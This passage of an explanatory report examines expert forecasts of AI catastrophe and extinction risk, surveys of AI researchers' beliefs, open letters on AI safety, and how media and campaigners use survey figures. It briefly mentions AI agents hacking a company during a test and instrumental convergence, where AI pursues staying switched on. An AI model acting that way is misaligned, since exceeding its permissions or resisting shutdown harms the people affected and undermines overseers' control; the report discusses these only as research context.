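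Even a well-worded question that a panel will settle by vote tests only whether people can predict the panel's opinion. The panel could be wrong, and its members will be judging a future they made forecasts about. A panel also could not confirm that extinction had happened, because none of its members would be alive.

### Tying the risk to the pace of progress

Conditional forecasts connect a distant risk to something that people will be able to observe sooner. For LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the XPT's scale, with more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

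| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. Experts typically attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk if progress is slow.

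These answers are more useful to a government than a single figure, because by the end of 2030 officials should have a fair idea which row applies and can change their plans to match. But they still won't know whether that row's forecast is accurate. If progress is rapid, the 10% forecast will be as hard to check as the XPT's 3%.

The fivefold difference may partly reflect conditions that accompany fast AI progress, so it doesn't show that slowing AI down would make a catastrophe five times less likely. Karger and colleagues illustrate this problem with masks in their 2021 paper. A forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate saves lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, AI may progress fastest in worlds where companies are racing and governments aren't paying attention, and both could raise the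 risk by themselves. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. LEAP respondents did say in their written reasons that speed itself is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, so at least part of the difference probably reflects cause and effect.

The same survey included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will be by 2035. People alive today will be able to score these forecasts. But someone who can predict accidents that kill 50 people may know little about what could kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million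 people.

Whether a near-term forecast counts as correct can also depend on the question's exact wording. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this, because the company had already released them. The adversarial collaboration looked for near-term questions that would change the two camps' minds, but most of the questions changed people's views very little.

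### What "more accurate" can mean

Some estimates can be shown to be wrong without waiting to see what happens. For example, two ESPAI averages put the risk from loss of control above the risk from AI in general, so they can't both be right. These checks catch contradictions, but they can't help anyone choose between 0.4% and 3%, because each estimate is internally consistent.

An organiser could get closer to a real test by writing 113 questions about serious AI accidents that would each resolve within a few years. If experts put each accident at about 3% and superforecasters at about 0.4%, the experts would expect three or four to happen, and the superforecasters none or one. If none happened, that result would be about 20 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimates as under the experts'. The accidents would have to be largely unrelated, which is difficult to arrange because one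 advance in AI could cause several of them. The organiser could also ask officials for their own forecasts before and after seeing the experts' pooled answers, to test directly whether expert opinion improves on what they already believed.

A good result would support the accuracy claim for AI accidents. Extending that claim to extinction requires assuming that the same skill carries over, and the XPT found no correlation between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. The accuracy of extinction forecasts can be tested only when they give a high probability for a near date. Nobody alive today can test whether a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is more accurate than a 0.4% chance, so anyone who prefers one forecast has to defend it with arguments about AI or reasons to trust the people who gave it.

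## How AI researchers respond to the opinions of other experts

When a researcher reads a colleague's estimate of extinction risk and starts working on safety the next month, it is hard to tell why. A colleague's opinion can affect a researcher in at least four ways, and most studies do not distinguish between them.

### Four ways an opinion can matter

Suppose a machine-learning researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% reads that the median among 2,778 colleagues is 5%. The researcher might treat this figure as evidence about the risk. If the colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten independent experts. A researcher who counts their own judgement as one more would average the eleven and arrive at

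(1% + 10 × 5%) / 11 ≈ 4.6%

Someone who had started at 20% should come down to 6.4% by the same reasoning.

Survey results might instead correct a false belief about colleagues. Some researchers may already worry about AI risk but assume that hardly anyone else does. Learning that many colleagues agree may not change their estimate of the risk, but it may make them feel freer to bring the subject up. This can only work on researchers who misjudged how common the worry is, and it would discourage those who had overestimated it.

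Reputation can matter even to someone who knows exactly how many colleagues are worried. A doctoral student may fear that a paper on extinction will look eccentric to reviewers and hiring committees. A recognised expert's public endorsement of the concern as deserving serious attention could make the paper safer to write, though it might not change the student's private estimate of the risk. The effect should be greatest on work that other people can see, such as publications.

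Answering a survey might also lead researchers to start thinking about the risk, even if nobody publishes the results. Someone who has never considered human extinction has to think about it briefly to enter a percentage, and may keep thinking about it afterwards. Alexander Kruel hoped for a similar effect when he emailed AI researchers to raise their awareness of the risk.

### Whether researchers misjudge their colleagues

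*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) examined whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models, have false beliefs about one another's views. In May and June 2022, 480 people gave their opinions on 32 statements and guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. The results cover the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in about the past three years, which is about 5% of all the researchers who had done so.

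This table shows some of the results, with the average guesses that Michael and colleagues (2023) give in the published version.

| Statement | Average guess | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
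| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

The respondents as a group had no false belief about their colleagues' views on catastrophe that a survey could correct. The method can detect such errors, because it showed that respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on other subjects.

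The match may be partly luck. The average guesses for the 32 statements ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure may guess near the middle, which produces smaller errors when the true figure is also near the middle. But only three statements had a lower average guess than the one about catastrophe, so the respondents knew that this view was less common than most.

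The average also hides individual mistakes. Across the whole survey, a typical guess was off by about 20 percentage points, and completely confident respondents did slightly worse than the rest. Some of this error comes from grouping the answers into five ranges. For example, a respondent who correctly chose 20–40% for catastrophe is counted as guessing 30%, which is 6 points too low. A researcher who guessed that fewer than 20% of colleagues took the possibility seriously might find the true figure encouraging, while one who guessed more than 60% might find it discouraging. Publishing the figure could therefore change which researchers engage with the subject without much changing how many do.

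Michael and colleagues worry that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they think important because they expect the community not to value it. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask how people chose their topics. Even a student who knew that 36% of the field think such a catastrophe plausible might not be very reassured, because there is a 70% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers would not think so. Reviewers can be fair to work whose premise they reject, but a cautious student may not want to depend on that. An endorsement could therefore matter even to people who know what their colleagues think.

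The 36% is hard to interpret. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the survey team, one reader noted that "plausible" might mean at least a 1% chance to some people and only "not completely impossible" to others. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the statement had set a lower threshold than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues also suspect that people answered partly to show which camp they were in. They argue that such problems should affect the guesses as well as the answers, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either number.

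Another reader of the summary had expected fewer NLP researchers to take artificial general intelligence seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic, and called the results a positive update. The survey clearly corrected this reader's belief about researchers, but the reader may not have been an AI researcher.

The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, and researchers have since heard much more about one another's views through open letters and the press. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the University College London survey, suggests that the language of existential risk has moved from a niche into the mainstream. If so, researchers probably risk less by voicing the concern now than they did in 2022. But a single survey can't show a trend, and researchers need to be asked again to guess their colleagues' views.

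### What researchers like to read

Researchers' responses to a concern may also depend on who explains it. In 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of introductory materials on AI safety. They recruited 28 researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The participants rated eight essays and talks on seven-point scales for how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

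Participants most liked a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own talk about what AI researchers think and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last, although Gates knew both were popular among effective altruists. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for a machine-learning audience, usually by other machine-learning researchers. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted more empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears.

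The request to hear from AI researchers hints that their endorsement matters. But the pieces by AI researchers were also more technical and less philosophical than the others, so the ratings can't show whether participants cared about the author or the content.

A reader of the study pointed out that people can like a text without finding it persuasive, so an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. The winning series came fairly close to that, since by this reader's account it explained the risk mostly in part of its last post. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

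Gates's talk is the most relevant of the eight because it reported expert opinion. According to *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* (Gates, 2022), the first 23 minutes cover recent progress in AI, researchers' timelines and the case for existential risk, and Gates's own findings come later. Participants rated the full 48 minutes they watched, so their ratings do not separate the expert opinion from the rest. They agreed with the talk about as much as with the pieces by Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Some may also have rated it more favorably out of politeness, because Gates was running the study.

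Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included a proper experiment. Field gave each participant one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions
- an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies, mostly ones other than AI
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
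- a WIRED article on AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk, as a baseline

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, one of which was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

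The different readings had similar effects, including the baseline article, which doesn't discuss the risk. The changes in people's answers may therefore come from answering the same questions twice, or from chance.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the five-point scale, a true difference of 0.4 points between the effects of two texts would go undetected more than half the time.

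Field suggests that readers received texts with expert backing better than alarming scenarios or press articles. But Russell's excerpt also differed from the others in argument and tone. The same text ranked fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study, so it may have come first in Field's study partly because the other texts were weaker.

### What conversations and talks change

Talking with researchers at length may have more effect than giving them something to read. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. As Gates explains in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the interviews included arguments for worrying about advanced AI, which Gates and the researcher then discussed. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs,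 and 12 (15%) said they had taken some new action at work because of it. Even if the other 15 interviewees would all have answered no, the shares would be 43% and 12%.

Those are high figures for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group. The researchers were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, which may have encouraged generous answers. A "lasting effect" could be in either direction, since someone might have come away convinced that the arguments were weak. Gates found that whether people sympathised with the arguments did not help predict whether they reported an effect.

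Thirteen researchers had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). The 11 of them who answered the follow-up question all reported no new action, and none of the 12 researchers who did take new action had expressed interest. This would happen by chance about 15% of the time even if interest made no difference, so it doesn't show that interested people are less likely to act. But it is a reason to measure engagement by what researchers do rather than by the interest they express.

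Many researchers wanted to know about specific projects close to their skills before they would consider working on alignment. Gates concluded that people who present the arguments should also offer concrete technical problems. A respected colleague's opinion might therefore convince a researcher that the risk is serious without leading them to work on it, because they don't know where to start.

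The interviews tested the combined effect of questions, arguments and personal attention, not the effect of hearing what other experts think. The same problem affects the Harvard event in March 2026, which Greg Kestin and Nate Soares describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human survival. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 estimated the risk both before and after the event.

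Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people did not change their answers, but 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to move towards concern:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
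| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from two people. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time. The two described themselves as experts, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether they worked on AI. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

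The pattern is much stronger in the other groups, but people were asked about their familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided they had known less than they thought, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

Well-informed people also hardly changed their views during the XPT's months of discussion. We should expect this if people treat opinions as evidence, because those who already have a lot of information should give less weight to other people's views. In the earlier example, a researcher who gave their own judgement as much weight as ten experts' would move only from 1% to 3%. But newcomers might move more because they can't yet spot the weak points in a speaker's argument, and we can't tell from these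 studies which explanation is right.

People's responses may also depend on whose opinion they hear. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants expected to follow safety researchers they trusted, while most sceptics did not expect to. A survey of thousands of anonymous researchers may therefore influence some readers less than one person they trust.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

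Experts in AI can still be newcomers to the arguments about its risks. One of the basic ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

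Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

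Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, colleagues' opinions could raise concern indirectly by getting sceptics to read the research. But the concern may come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Another factor, such as having friends who work on safety, could also produce both the knowledge and the concern.

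The sample makes the relationship even harder to interpret. About 9% of respondents worked on AI safety, and most of these came from a fellowship in the subject, so they knew its vocabulary. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This small group could account for much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would help check this, but it still could not show whether knowledge of the vocabulary or concern about the risks came first.

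Before the Harvard event, however, audience members who knew more about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of members who knew less. Everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who were new to the arguments and unworried may have stayed away.

Field's readings produced no clear change in views, and because they were randomly assigned, they are a better test of cause and effect than the correlation. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, which may be too little time to make anyone familiar with a subject. A stronger test would give half of a group of AI researchers a short course in the main concepts, then compare the two halves' views several months later.

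### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these studies kept a text the same and changed only who endorsed it. An experimenter could do this without making any false statement about who supports the text. A famous professor and an unknown graduate student could write and sign an article together, and some participants would see only the professor's name while others would see only the student's.

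To separate endorsement from the other effects, the experimenter could invite published AI researchers to take a survey and divide those who accept into five groups at random:

| Group | What its members get | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions on an unrelated subject | | |
| 2 | Questions about AI risk | Group 1 | Being asked |
| 3 | The risk questions and the article under the student's name | Group 2 | The argument |
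| 4 | The risk questions and the article under the professor's name | Group 3 | Endorsement |
| 5 | The risk questions and accurate figures on what colleagues think | Group 2 | Learning colleagues' views |

Before showing group 5 the figures, the experimenter would ask its members to guess them. If the figures work by correcting false beliefs about colleagues' views, people who guessed too low should become more willing to discuss the risk, and people who guessed too high less willing. If they work as evidence about the risk, the effect should depend on whether colleagues' estimates of the risk are above or below the participant's own.

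A year later, the experimenter would ask all participants for a confidential estimate of the risk, and check public records for new papers, workshop submissions and talks on AI safety. If the professor's name led to more public work but didn't change the confidential estimates, it probably made the subject more respectable. If the estimates changed too, participants probably also took the endorsement as evidence about the risk.

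Suppose 15% of the people who saw the student's name took some new action, the same share as in Gates's interviews, and 20% of those who saw the professor's name did. The experiment would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 ESPAI would be enough for three groups, and the 5,318 who finished the University College London survey would be enough for all five.

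Even this design could underestimate the effect on reputation. A student who reads that a famous professor takes extinction seriously may still keep quiet if the student's supervisor and reviewers haven't read the same thing. The experimenter could partly address this by assigning whole university departments to a group, so that colleagues know what the others have read. But members of a department tend to be similar, so each adds less information, as with experts whose errors are correlated. With ten people per department and a correlation of 0.05 between their responses, each group would need about 1,300 people instead of 900.

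## What published surveys and signed statements do to the debate

Nobody can run such an experiment on a famous open letter, because researchers in every group will have heard of it. The only way to judge its effect on the field is to compare researchers' views and work before and after the letter, but AI usually changed a lot in between.

### The 2015 letter on beneficial AI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do", and did not mention extinction. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including Stuart Russell and the three founders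 of DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

The request was mild enough for people with very different views to support it. Thomas Dietterich signed as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), although he later refused to take part in the ESPAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed too. The list was good evidence that research on safe AI had become respectable, but it didn't show how large the signatories thought the risk was.

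Funding followed within months, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced $7 million for 37 research teams, paid for by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the recipients had organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the grants.

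The staff also had doubts. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had become more worried about researchers who present their existing plans as safety research. Many of the projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than the staff would expect to pay for one graduate student.

These results are stronger evidence about the grants than about the signatures. The best evidence that the letter itself had an effect is that an official at the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on such calls than it had expected. However, it was reviewing its own grant, and FLI's staff read the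 review before publication.

AI researchers' stated views also changed. Grace and colleagues report that the share of ESPAI respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, which is too large a change to be due to chance. But the letter came out before the first of these surveys, so its influence would have had to be gradual, and AI systems became able to write fluent text in the meantime. The surveys can't be used to tell how much of the change was due to the letter and how much to this progress in AI.

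### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement proposed no policy and gave no probability, so researchers who put the risk at 1% and researchers who put it at 50% could both sign it.

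The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share those concerns. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A doctoral student who reads privately that Geoffrey Hinton is worried may still fear that a supervisor will find the subject eccentric. A list of names on the front page helps more, because the student can assume that the supervisor has seen it too.

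To test this, someone would have to ask researchers how free they feel to discuss extinction. The ESPAI didn't ask, but its organisers surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, so we can compare other answers from before and after the statement:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
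| Wanted society to give safety research a higher priority | 68% | 70% |
| Thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research | 59% | 55% |

None of these figures suggests that the statement made AI researchers much more worried. The rise from 68% to 70% could easily be due to chance, since only 263 people answered that question in 2022. But other events could have cancelled out the statement's effect. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and another famous letter on AI safety all appeared between the two surveys, and an impressive new product might have made some researchers more hopeful while the statement made others more afraid.

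Researchers can also agree that a problem is important without wanting to work on it. The ESPAI summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The same was true in 2022.

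### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. By the end of the month FLI had counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The total later passed 134,000.

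*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The list seems aimed more at politicians and voters than at other researchers.

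Signatories described the statement in different ways. In Hardin's press release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that "experts want to ban" superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Tegmark also says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This figure appears to come from an FLI poll in which 5% supported unregulated development, so it would include everyone who chose any other answer. A more direct result from the same poll is that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

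A list of signatures can't show what experts as a group want, because nobody counts the people who read the statement and declined to sign. The 2023 ESPAI did ask a whole sample what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic. 35% of respondents chose slower progress than at present, including only 5% who chose "much slower", and 39% chose faster. In the 2026 survey mentioned at the start of this report, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure any change.

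Politicians did move towards what the signatories wanted. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is stricter than the statement, which set conditions for lifting the prohibition. In the same week, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

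Other events explain the timing better than a statement from eleven months earlier. That summer, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning spread much further after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed it and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Americans were already unhappy with AI over jobs and power bills. Even Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, cited the incidents, not the statement, when he called on governments to act. The statement may have made a ban easier to propose, but nobody has shown that it did.

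Hubinger's post is a striking example of an expert's endorsement increasing attention from the public and politicians, but the claim about engagement concerns what AI researchers do.

### How reporters and campaigners use survey figures

Expert surveys can also reach a large audience. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Most people who hear about a survey never see the paper, though, so reporters and campaigners shape what they learn by choosing which figure to quote and how to word it.

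In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI at least a 5% chance, including 38% who gave it at least 10%. The other 42% gave it less than 5%. Semafor's headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, reduced this range of views to one shared estimate. The article then said that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance", omitting the words "at least", so readers could not tell how widely the answers varied.

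Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made a different mistake. It put a 5% chance on AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but that figure came from questions that didn't mention control. The median on the question about losing control was 10%. Both articles also left out disempowerment, which the direct questions about extinction had included.

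Readers can misunderstand even a correct report of the median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Reporters could avoid most such misunderstandings by adding a sentence such as "about six in ten researchers gave at least a 5% chance, and about four in ten gave at least 10%".

Campaigners tend to prefer the share who gave at least 10%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 48% from 2022 and describes the sample as 738 conference attendees. The organisers had actually invited authors of conference papers, and 559 of them answered that question. The 48% was correct for 2022, but the figure fell to 38% a year later in a much larger sample. The campaigners could have used the 2023 data and still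 said "about half", because 47% gave at least 10% that year when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Because the share depends on which question is used, either side can easily pick the one that suits it.

A petition for the 2026 bill, Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, says that top AI scientists give AI "a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity". It omits the share of researchers who hold this view, so a member of Congress who reads it can't tell whether few or many do. The group doesn't name a source, and the number may come from Hubinger or another individual rather than a survey.

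People outside the field may also interpret the same number differently. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The public may be right to take the number literally, since the comparison with a plane is fair if researchers do mean 10%. Researchers who only mean that they are very unsure should say so.

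Publicity can also put researchers off. Scientific American reports that some distrusted the 2023 survey because organisations linked to effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies that movement's campaigns on AI, said some people in the AI community were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, and she predicted a backlash.

### A survey that sceptics cite

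People who think the debate exaggerates AI's potential can also cite survey results. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, 76% of the 475 respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast this survey with the ESPAI because the AAAI asked researchers about their own field instead of treating them as forecasters.

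The result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers expect larger versions of today's systems to match people at everything, but it doesn't show that they consider AI safe. A respondent might expect a new method within ten years and give extinction a 20% chance after that. Campaigners for caution could also quote the survey, because the same respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly, by 77% to 23%.

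The answers are also forecasts of what a technology can do, and experts have recently underestimated AI in several such forecasts. Some members of the LEAP panel, for example, wrongly thought AI would need entirely new architectures to solve a Millennium problem. Solving such a problem is not the same as having general intelligence, so the 76% could still be right, but the size of their majority doesn't guarantee that they are.

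Similarly, Responsible AI UK asked in a headline whether researchers were concerned about existential risk and answered "Our survey suggests not". The survey, by University College London, had asked only what worried them *most*. Like the journalists who wrote "5%", the headline writer drew a general conclusion from a narrow result.

### What messages about consensus can do

Supporters of publishing expert opinion can point to climate change, where researchers have tested the effect of telling people what scientists think. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The figure became famous through a 2013 review by John Cook and colleagues, who found that about 97% of the paper abstracts that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to humans.

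In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a test of the message on about 10,500 people in 27 countries. The average person who read the message had a more accurate view of how far scientists agree than about 68% of those who didn't. It had much less effect on beliefs about climate change itself, where the average reader was more convinced than only 52% to 54% of non-readers. It did not measurably increase support for public action.

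Telling people that scientists agree mostly changes what they think scientists believe. AI researchers who hear their colleagues' opinions may likewise change their view of what others in the field believe but keep doing the same work.

The comparison with climate change probably overstates the effect of expert surveys on AI, because AI experts disagree. Climate messages report near-unanimity on a question about which scientists have a great deal of data. An honest message about extinction from AI would report that many experts put the chance below 1% and many others at 10% or more. Campaigners could instead quote the 70% of ESPAI respondents who want safety research to have a higher priority, but sceptics can answer with the AAAI's 76%. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that is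 hard to turn into a slogan.

Telling people that climate scientists agree also works by correcting a mistake, since many people underestimate how much the scientists agree. But the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 were not mistaken, on average, about their colleagues' views on AI catastrophe.

### When published opinions shape later answers

If publishing expert opinion does change researchers' views, it weakens the case that the surveys are accurate. Pooling judgments works best when experts form them independently, which researchers no longer do once they have read last year's survey.

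Suppose ten researchers each decide independently whether AI poses a serious risk, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Six say yes and four say no. Each "yes" favours a serious risk by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and each "no" counts equally against it. Four of the answers on each side cancel, so the survey as a whole favours a serious risk by

1.5² = 2.25 to 1

Newspapers report the majority view, and two of the four who said no switch sides because they don't want to be in the minority. The next survey finds eight yes answers and two no. A reader who treats these as ten fresh judgements will calculate odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, but the evidence still supports odds of only 2.25 to 1, because nobody has learned anything new about AI.

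If the newspaper reports had instead led the two researchers to read the arguments and they found them convincing, their new answers would reflect judgement as well as influence, and the larger majority would be better evidence than the first. But the survey results would look the same in both cases. Influence can also reduce the value of a very large survey. If publicity raised the correlation between experts' errors from 0.1 to 0.3, the ESPAI's thousands of respondents would provide about as much information as three independent experts instead of ten.

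Signed statements are designed so that early signatures influence later ones. People deciding whether to sign can usually see who already has, and organisers put the most famous names first because those names persuade others. This makes a statement better at showing that a concern is respectable, but it also makes the ten-thousandth signature much weaker evidence about the risk than the first.

### Whether the steady 5% shows independence

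The median respondent to the ESPAI put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If statements and headlines were making researchers more afraid, that figure should have risen. The survey can detect changes of opinion, since respondents in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than respondents in 2022 had. The steady median is therefore reasonable evidence that publicity did not greatly increase the typical researcher's fear.

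The steady median is weak evidence that respondents answer independently. Respondents mostly choose round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many people change their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10% fell by ten points, but the median did not move. Publicity could also keep the median steady, because someone who has read that researchers say 5% may give the same answer. Such copying would bring the mean closer to 5% too. The mean did fall towards 5% on the long-run question, but it rose slightly on the question that asked directly about AI causing extinction or disempowerment.

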